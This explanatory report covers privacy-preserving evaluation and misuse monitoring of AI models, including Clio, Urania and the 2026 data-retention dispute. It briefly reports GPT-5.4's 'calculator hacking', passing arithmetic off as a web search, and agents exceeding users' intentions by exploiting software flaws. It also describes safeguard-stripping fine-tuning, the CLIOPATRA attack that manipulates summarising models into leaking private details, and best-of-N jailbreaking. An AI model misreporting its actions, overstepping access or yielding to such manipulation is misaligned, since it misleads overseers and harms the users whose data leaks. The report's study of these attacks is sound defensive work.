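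The same noise hides anything rare, as Apple intended. Among 10,000 devices, each message would get about 50 random reports, give or take 7, so Apple could not detect a message that only one device had actually chosen. In a related system for short image prompts, hundreds of people have to use the same term before Apple can discover it. The method is therefore good for building tests of common uses, but it will miss the unusual requests that may cause the worst failures.

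A bank could use a similar method with its AI developer. The developer would send artificial questions, the bank's computers would match them to real questions from its advisers, and only noisy counts would leave the bank. But the matches might miss what makes a question difficult, as the numerical summaries did in Lin and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

### Worst-case tests of downloadable models

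Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the developer will usually never see the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with downloadable weights, argues that tests should therefore include the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. The developer then tries to find out how dangerous the model could become instead of predicting how people will use it.

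In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, they trained private copies of it to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

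Overall, the retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model had not reached the High level, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

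A low score on such a test is convincing only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have matched that effort, since their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. Someone may also find a better method years later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, which if anything makes gpt-oss look more dangerous. But such comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually produce a very dangerous model without any single release standing out. The researchers therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

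METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to state clearly what result would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. Outsiders who see the scores therefore cannot check how close they came to stopping the release.

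OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

Worst-case tests provide almost no evidence about everyday mistakes. Suppose a hospital downloads gpt-oss and retrains it to summarise patient records. The study does not show how often the summaries will leave out an allergy. Anyone can replay WildChat conversations with the downloaded model, but they are the wrong kind of request for testing the hospital's version. The hospital would learn more by having its doctors check a few hundred summaries of its own records.

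## Can usage be studied without anyone reading the conversations?

Anthropic has Claude models read users' conversations so that its researchers do not have to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that does this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It groups conversations and shows researchers the size and a short description of each group, but not the conversations themselves. An evaluator could use such a tool to find out what people ask a model to do, or to count how often the model fails. Counting failures is much harder, because most failures are rare and the model reading the conversations may not recognise them.

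### How Clio works

A researcher first writes questions about the conversations, such as what task the user wants done. A small Claude model then reads each conversation and answers in a sentence or two. It is instructed to leave out names and other private details. If someone pastes in a CV and asks for help applying to a particular hospital, the answer might be that the user wanted help with a job application.

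Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different users. For each group left, a larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description. Another model then rates every description for privacy, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation. If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as the language of the conversation, Clio counts how often each one occurs. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

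Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for catching misuse, which protects privacy less. It skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, its results can lead back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. In one case, it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but reviewers found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

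### How accurate are the groups?

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations without being given the topics, and then matched each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers think part of this drop came from the test itself, because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples and some topics overlapped.

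The team also checked real conversations by hand, because they are probably harder to sort than ones Claude wrote to fit a topic. They read 200, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the requests in a long conversation about several things. In a separate check of 5,904 conversations, about 3% did not clearly belong in the group Clio had assigned them to.

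Staff had to read conversations to do these checks. A tool like Clio can spare people from reading a million conversations, but someone still has to read a few hundred to check its answers.

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. A model judged that about 10% of them contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The figure fell to 1.5% for summaries of single conversations, and to zero for the group descriptions that researchers see. The judging model was 98% accurate on 1,237 examples with known answers.

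Descriptions can be much less private if the software quotes users instead of paraphrasing them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted traceable text, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the descriptions quoted examples, planted text appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups whose conversations contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or the planted text. This stopped every leak, but the software had been told what to look for. The size limit also removed 22 of the 54 groups, and an evaluator looking for unusual failures might have wanted those small groups.

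### Can someone trick the tool into revealing a conversation?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied an attacker who tries to defeat Clio, unlike the users in Anthropic's privacy test. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one synthetic medical conversation, and repeated this for 100 different medical conversations. The attacker knew the imaginary patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn a disease from the patient's medical history. The attacker planted conversations that were likely to be grouped with the patient's and that manipulated the models into including the patient's details in the group's description.

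The attack worked best when Alibaba's Qwen models read and summarised the conversations. It then exposed the medical history in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. With Claude models, it gave an answer in only 17% of cases, but all of those answers were correct. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, but someone guessing this way can't tell which guesses are right.

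The attack succeeded much less often as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Across all the models tested, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease, and it gave more than half of them the highest privacy score. Its reasoning was often that a description with an age, a gender and an illness names nobody, but the attacker already knew whose details they were.

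#### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the group descriptions from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave them to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, whose team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. Anthropic reports that the team identified no one. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the link did not identify a particular person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

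Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. Even then, the study's random sample would have to include enough of the planted conversations to form a group, and both the automated checks and the staff reviewing the results would have to miss them.

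Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers know what a study will ask, so one of them, or an acquaintance, could plant conversations at the right time. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who misuse a study's design, but not the two working together. They add that malicious users reportedly already send AI services huge numbers of conversations, and they think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

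Neither side has tested the attack under the conditions of the pilot. The Imperial team received finished descriptions, so they could not plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues included the patient's conversation in every run, whereas random sampling would usually leave it out. If a study samples one conversation in 400, any given conversation has a 0.25% chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants.

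An attacker therefore seems unlikely to succeed in targeting a chosen person through a large study of consumer chats. A hospital that ran the same tool on every conversation with its public chatbot would have more reason to worry, because it would have far fewer conversations, all of them would be in the study, and anyone could add more.

### A mathematical limit on what the results reveal

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions, which is why a manipulated model can break it. Differential privacy instead limits what the results can reveal, whatever the attacker knows. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a set of conversations into published results, and let E be any collection of possible results. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every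 such x, x′ and E

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, the factor is at most about 2.7. Someone who sees the results can therefore learn only a little about whether a particular conversation was in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more random noise.

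Tamkin and colleagues had thought such a guarantee would be difficult to give for a tool that writes rich descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a project at Google, gives one by severely restricting what the descriptions can draw on. It also starts by summarising conversations and turning the summaries into numbers. A private clustering method then finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, adding enough noise that no single conversation can move the centres much. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.

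Next, a model reads a sample of conversations from each group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the group's description from these keywords alone. Even if a planted conversation completely fooled the first model, it could change only its own keywords, at most five.

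Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε set to 25, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. When the attacker gave an answer, it was right in only 15% to 51% of cases, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With ε at 50, the attack was right in 58% to 100% of cases. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

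Urania's formal privacy guarantee removes a lot of detail from its results. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared its results with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy protection. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found.

| ε for finding groups | ε for choosing keywords | Topics also found by Urania |
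|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The values of ε for the different steps add up. Including another 1 for the group sizes, the total is 16 in the weakest private setting and 4 in the strictest, not counting the ε for choosing the keyword list. At 16, one conversation could make a result almost nine million times more likely, so the formal guarantee means very little. The factor falls to about 55 in the strictest setting, but Urania then misses more than nine topics in ten.

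Better methods might recover some of this loss. Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to their clustering method, which often put the centres of groups far from real conversations. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the weakest setting to 300 in the strictest. The surviving descriptions were not noticeably worse, and a language model preferred them to the simplified Clio's at least 62% of the time. But an evaluator cannot tell from these descriptions which uses are missing.

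Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If someone has 50 conversations about the same illness, the ε for all of them together is 50 times as large.

### Why rare failures are the hardest to publish

Noise makes counts less inaccurate than descriptions because counting is simpler. Urania protects a count by adding a random whole number k, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). If ε is 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

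GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, in which it passed off arithmetic as a web search, occurred about 35 times per 100,000 replies, or 350 times in a million. Noise of plus or minus 1.4 changes that count by about 0.4%. This is much less than the chance variation between samples of a million replies, which is about plus or minus 19.

The added noise would hide a failure that occurred only once in the million replies. The published count would be zero or less about 27% of the time, and if the failure had never occurred, it would be 1 or more just as often. Differential privacy is designed to hide this difference, because a reader who could tell a count of 1 from a count of 0 would know whether one particular conversation was in the data.

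Checking for many kinds of failure makes this worse. If a developer checked for 1,000 failures that never happened, about 270 of them would get a published count of at least 1. Publishing only counts of 10 or more would reduce the chance of even one such false alarm to about 3%, but it would also hide most real failures that occur less than once in 100,000 replies.

A larger sample solves this problem, because the noise stays the same size as the count grows. In 100 million replies, a one-in-a-million failure would appear about 100 times, and noise of plus or minus 1.4 would hardly matter. OpenAI or Google could analyse that many replies, but a hospital could not. Protecting people rather than single conversations requires more noise. If one person can add up to 20 to a count, the noise has to be 20 times larger, or about plus or minus 28.

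Google already uses this kind of counting in Recorder, a phone app that transcribes and summarises audio (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). When users agree to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and send them to Google. Only approved software can decrypt the transcripts, and it runs inside a sealed part of the processor that Google cannot look into. A small open-weight model sorts each transcript into a topic, such as reminders or business meetings, and only noisy totals leave the sealed area. The published example uses an ε of 1 and protects each user, not just each transcript. Outsiders can check which code is running, although the hardware has known weaknesses.

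The developer can change the question the model answers without weakening the guarantee, because the noise is added after the model answers. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a model in the sealed area grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. That would bring evaluators much closer to measuring a failure rate on private data than a list of topics does. But the published example covers only topics, and noisy totals would not show whether the grader was right.

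### What outside researchers did with Clio

The 2026 pilot tested whether people outside Anthropic could do useful research without seeing conversations. Anthropic worked with a Stanford language technology laboratory, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team, none of them from business customers. The researchers received only descriptions of groups of conversations, with counts.

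The contracts let Anthropic review the work for four things: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the researchers may publish them even if they embarrass the company. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each study's groups, including some that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers the reason each time. It has also published the results it gave the researchers, so others can check how they interpreted the groups, but not whether Claude interpreted the conversations correctly.

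The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. If the finding is right, a pre-release test of mostly low-stakes requests would miss a large part of how people use Claude.

METR is studying how much time Claude Code saves its users by having Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Since nobody could check these estimates against the private conversations, METR compared Claude's judgments with known times from an earlier study of programmers and found that the two were correlated. This is a sensible check that other studies could copy, but it wouldn't catch a consistent overestimate. If Claude's estimates were all twice the real times, they would correlate perfectly with them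 and still greatly exaggerate the savings.

### Questions that produce misleading answers

The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's staff revise theirs over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this on Claude conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether the answers made sense.

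Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading groups on Claude conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues had found that many of its conversations were requests for image-generator prompts, whereas the most common use of Claude was building websites and apps. For example, a question about the mood a user wants to create would work for a story, but a model asked the same question about a faulty database will make up an answer. The researchers had in effect tested their questions on one population and used them on another, so the questions themselves were subject to distribution shift. Anthropic withdrew all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault.

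A question that requires a judgment about every conversation is particularly risky. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise a conversation in which it behaved well, it will still find fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations went wrong. If researchers ask what the assistant did badly, Claude will still give 1,000 answers, and the tool will sort all of them into groups that describe a problem.

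The descriptions can then make these problems sound worse. Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour, which helps Anthropic's staff notice real misuse, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's title also tends to reflect its most worrying members more than its typical ones.

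Anthropic recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations that may contain a problem before grouping them. It also advises against using the size of open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations in its Claude app cover several topics.

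In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues measured how accurately Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it judges Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings, so their accuracy figures do not settle this. They did test one kind of judgment by having both Claude and staff score 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The rank correlation was 0.84, which is high enough to help staff decide what to investigate first. But it does not show what share of conversations is harmful, since Claude could score everything one point too high and still rank the conversations just as well.

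### Using the results in an evaluation

These tools measure the mix of uses more reliably than failure rates. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026, and sorted them into more than 800 occupations and 300 household activities. They found that 14% of conversational use was for work. They could not see the content of paid requests through Google's API, so they warn that the study may under-represent business use.

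An evaluator could use such a share to reweight a test result, and small errors in the share would change the result only slightly. For the chatbot that fails in 1% of casual uses and 10% of professional ones, the overall failure rate is 2.3% if 14% of uses are professional and 2.4% if 16% are.

A bank could calculate these shares for its own advisers' conversations without Anthropic's help, because Annamalai and colleagues built a working copy of Clio from the published method and ran it with models that anyone can download.

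The same small errors matter far more when the tool counts rare failures. Suppose the model that reads the conversations recognises 94% of those it should count and wrongly counts 1% of the others. If 20% of conversations are about programming, it will report 0.94 × 20% + 0.01 × 80% = 19.6%, which is nearly right. If it looks for a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, it will find about 33 of them but also flag about 1,000 ordinary replies, so the reported rate will be about 30 times too high. Neither differential privacy nor a larger sample would correct this.

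Comparing two models with the same tool would not help much either. If the new model failed twice as often as the old one, the share of flagged replies would rise only from 1.03% to 1.07%. A slight change in what users ask could easily cause the same increase.

A grader written for one kind of failure can be much more precise. OpenAI's grader flagged calculator hacking in 11 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so it must have wrongly flagged at most about one ordinary reply in 9,000. A developer could run graders like this inside a private tool and publish only the totals. The developer would still need to know how accurate the graders were on the private conversations, because a grader tested on public chats could fail on private ones, as the pilot's questions did.

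To find out, the developer could ask some users for permission to read the conversations that the grader flags. With the less precise model above, only about 3 in 100 flagged replies would be real failures. If reviewers read 100 flagged replies and found 3 failures, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the model would have caught between 6 and 88 failures per 100,000 replies. Reviewers would have to read many more flagged replies for a useful estimate, and some unflagged conversations to see what the model had missed.

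An evaluator who is only deciding what to test next does not need an accurate rate. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and often missed sexually explicit text when users asked for a translation. The developer can easily write test cases for both mistakes for the next version without using anyone's conversation.

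## How can a developer monitor content it may not keep?

Clio and similar tools work on conversations that the developer keeps. Many businesses do not allow a developer to keep theirs, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how to offer their strongest models to these customers safely. Each then designed a system in which software checks for misuse across many conversations without the company's employees seeing any of them. The systems check for hackers and stolen logins, but a developer could use much of the same technology to measure how often its model gives wrong answers.

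### The dispute over 30-day retention

Anthropic's June 9 rule required 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, even for customers whose contracts promised zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned companies that using one of these models voided their zero-retention agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

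The rule was meant to catch attackers who spread their work over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. Software that checks each request and then deletes it can't connect it to the other 299. A stolen login is also hard to spot this way, because each of the thief's requests may look ordinary. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

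OpenAI agreed about the problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in a later one. An honest security engineer could ask either question.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect a pattern over time without keeping some data. It may not need to keep everything. For example, software could spot 300 near-identical requests by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each one. Houze's example is harder because, when the first question arrives, nobody can tell which of its details will matter later. Even then, it is unclear how long the data should be kept. Help Net Security's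 *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires exactly 30 days.

Customers generally understood the security argument, but many in regulated industries still could not use the models. A bank that lets another company store confidential data may have to notify its own clients, change its contracts and check the storage against internal rules. Some firms hold privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read. A court can also order a company to preserve data it has stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never had their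 data.

The rule also led an independent evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, to decline to run its verified tests of Fable 5. The foundation tests AI models on questions it keeps private, and Anthropic would have stored the questions. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without permission, but the foundation would have had to take its word for that.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike it and that this could hurt its business. On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention with its strongest models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy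 customers.

On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers, including large US banks, helped design the safeguards. Until they were ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero retention, though Anthropic generally limited this to customers' internal business applications.

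Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The beta covers Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and Microsoft's is due to follow. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the temporary zero-retention arrangement for eligible users of Fable 5 and 5.1 expires after December 31, 2026.

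OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical paper about it, but it is unclear whether the company has done either. On November 25, it began testing a related product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers.

### One conversation under each system

Suppose that a thief steals a bank employee's login and asks a model Houze's two questions a week apart.

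Under the 30-day rule, if the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic stores both conversations. Its software compares them and flags the account. An approved reviewer may then read what the thief wrote, which Anthropic can use to decide whether the flag was correct. Anthropic records every such access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

With Private Safety Processing, the two conversations stay either on infrastructure the bank controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the bank controls. OpenAI's software reads and links them. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the questions came from the bank's own security team, the bank can appeal and choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

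With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank keeps the conversations in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and writes a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security staff retrieve the alert and investigate it using their own logs. On Amazon's and Google's services, the cloud company runs the software, and all the data stays in its environment. Customers must opt in to each protection separately, so a bank that already uses its own encryption keys may still need to opt in to storing the conversations in its own account.

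| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic | The bank, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The bank |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless the bank adds its own | The bank | The bank |
| What reads every conversation | Anthropic's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic's reviewers | The bank's staff | The bank's staff |
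| What the developer learns | The content of flagged conversations | The alert's category and severity | No content, and it is unclear whether it gets a copy of the alert |

The bank is better placed than Anthropic to investigate the theft because it can ask the employee whether she wrote the questions. But an alert sent only to the customer doesn't help if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations.

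The bank's staff spend time investigating alerts, and its cloud provider charges it for storing and moving the data. Forrester says one purpose of the original 30-day rule was to reduce false alarms. Under the new system, however, Anthropic does not use the conversations to train its classifiers, and the bank's staff decide whether each alarm was right. Unless they report back, Anthropic cannot learn how often its software is wrong.

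### Can the company's software still read the conversations?

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that hiding content from a company's employees does not hide it from the company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation before scanning it, wherever the conversation is stored. The objection is correct even when the bank controls the keys, because the bank must let the software use them. Controlling the keys does let the bank stop the scanning by withdrawing that permission, but the bank might then lose access to the model.

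However, the bank already lets the developer's software read each prompt once to answer it. Monitoring adds a later reading by a program that compares many conversations and sends out a result. The bank therefore needs to know what this program can send, who can change it and what it looks for. Excluding employees protects the bank from a curious engineer, but it would not stop a bug from copying prompts into an error log, an intruder from taking over the program, or the developer from widening its definition of misuse.

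When the objection appeared in August, neither company had published its exact criteria or an independent audit of its design. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying that it works as described.

Even a short alert reveals something about a customer's work. If OpenAI received several high-severity alerts about biology from a drug company, it might guess what the company was researching without reading any of its conversations. The alerts would disclose much less than 30 days of conversations, but a customer with secret projects might still object.

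### What 40 alerts can mean

A developer that reports "only 40 alerts" has not measured how often its model is misused. The number of real cases is

real cases = alerts × (share of alerts that are correct) / (share of real cases caught)

The table shows three situations that would each produce 40 alerts in a month.

| Correct alerts | Share of real cases caught | Real cases | Conversations that month | Real cases per 100,000 conversations |
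|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 80% | 5 | 10 million | 0.05 |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 40 | 1 million | 4 |
| 36 of 40 | 10% | 360 | 100,000 | 360 |

The highest rate is 7,200 times the lowest. The customer can count its conversations and investigate its alerts to find what share are correct. The developer may be able to estimate the number of conversations from its billing records, but if the customer buys through a cloud company, the developer may not have those either.

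The share of real cases caught is much harder to measure, because someone has to search the conversations the monitor did not flag. Suppose the bank has 100,000 conversations, reads 1,000 unflagged ones and finds no misuse. By the rule of three, up to about 3 in every 1,000 could still be misuse, or about 300 in all. With 36 correct alerts, the monitor could be catching anywhere from 11% to 100% of cases.

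The bank could learn more by testing the monitor with simulated attacks. If its security staff imitated 100 known attacks and the monitor caught 80, it would probably catch between 71% and 87% of attacks of that kind. The test would not show how well the monitor catches other kinds. For instance, it might miss an attacker who waited so long between steps that the first step had dropped out of the window before the last one arrived. Anthropic has not disclosed how long its window is, according to Help Net Security.

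Somebody can also check unflagged conversations only if they were kept. For most OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. For Fable 5, it retains all traffic by default. The first policy is better for privacy, but it leaves AWS unable to check for conversations the classifier missed.

The developer also has to decide what to count. Because these monitors link conversations, one alert may cover a single exchange or several hundred. Forty alerts could come from 40 dishonest employees or from one stolen login flagged 40 times. Changes from month to month can also be misread. If alerts rise from 40 to 60 after a new model arrives, the model may be easier to misuse, but the bank may also have more users, or the developer may have made the monitor more sensitive.

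Some alerts do concern the model's own behaviour. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's system can help identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. One confirmed case would show that the model can do this, but not how often it does. If the customer shared the details, the developer could build a test from the case.

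The monitors are not designed to notice ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong maturity date for a bond. Anthropic may not be permitted to study such mistakes even in the conversations it stores itself under the 30-day rule, since its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said the retention was for "trust and safety purposes".

### Counting wrong answers inside the deployer's systems

To measure ordinary mistakes, the developer could send the bank a grader, a program that looks for one kind of error, and get back only totals. The new monitoring systems make this easier, because a bank that uses one may already store its conversations in one place and let the developer's software read them. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers without the text behind them, even under zero retention.

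Suppose the developer wants to know how often the model's summaries contain a wrong figure or date. It first fixes the grader's instructions, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. The bank's computers draw a random 10,000 of the month's 200,000 summaries and run the grader on them. It flags 500. The bank's staff then check a random 200 of the flagged summaries and find that 120 (60%) really are wrong. They also check 400 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and find 4 errors (1%). The estimated error rate is

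(500 × 60% + 9,500 × 1%) / 10,000 = 3.95%

The grader alone would have given a rate of 5%. The staff's checks correct both its false alarms and its misses. The true rate is probably between about 3% and 5.5%, and most of this uncertainty arises because the staff found only four errors among the unflagged summaries. The developer needs only the counts, with some random noise added (differential privacy) if even these could expose a client.

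A large bank could afford the grading. Forrester gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. If each summary came from a prospectus of 50,000 tokens, a grader at that price would cost about $5,000 to read all 10,000 prospectuses. The staff's checks would probably cost more, because 600 checks at ten minutes each would take 100 hours of work by people who understand prospectuses.

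The same method can measure how the bank's staff use the model, or compare two models on the same questions. It can't measure outcomes that nobody recorded. To find out whether the errors harmed anyone, the bank would have to link the summaries to its own records of complaints or losses.

### Federated evaluation

In federated evaluation, the developer runs the same test at several deployers, each of which keeps its data and sends back only its results. The developer can then combine these results into an overall rate, weighting each deployer by its share of use.

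The overall rate can hide a bad result at a small deployer, as in the pooled audits of hiring software, so the developer should report results separately for each site that has enough data. When researchers tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems and reported each site separately, the results varied widely.

Deployers do most of the work in a federated evaluation. Every site has to put its records into a form that the developer's software can read, as Mass General Brigham did before testing Epic's model. The sites also have to agree on what counts as an error, or differences in their staff's judgment will look like differences in the model. For example, one bank might accept a rounded figure in a summary where another would mark it as wrong.

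Deployers with the time and confidence to take part are probably not typical. A bank that already checks its summaries carefully may be more likely to volunteer than one that has never checked them.

The developer also has to trust each deployer's sample. A bank could leave out its most sensitive conversations, or an employee could remove embarrassing ones. One safeguard is to choose the sample as requests arrive, before anyone knows how the model will answer. For example, the developer's software could randomly mark one in 20 conversations for later grading and count them. If it marked 10,000 and the bank graded only 8,000, the developer would know that 2,000 were missing, though not what was in them.

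### Secure hardware

A bank may not want to run a developer's program on its private data without knowing what the program does, and the developer may not want to hand over its grader or an unreleased model. Confidential computing, the technique behind Google's Recorder statistics, addresses both concerns by processing the data in a sealed part of the processor.

First, the bank or an auditor inspects the grader's code and records its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. When the program starts, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key built into the chip, a step called remote attestation. The bank's system checks the signature and releases the key that decrypts the conversations only if the two fingerprints match. The program then decrypts the conversations, grades them and sends out the totals.

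This would answer much of the objection about the company's software. The software would still read everything, but the bank could verify which program was running and that it had no way to send out the text. The bank's confidence would depend on how well the code was inspected, since a matching fingerprint proves only that the running code is the code that was inspected, including any bugs.

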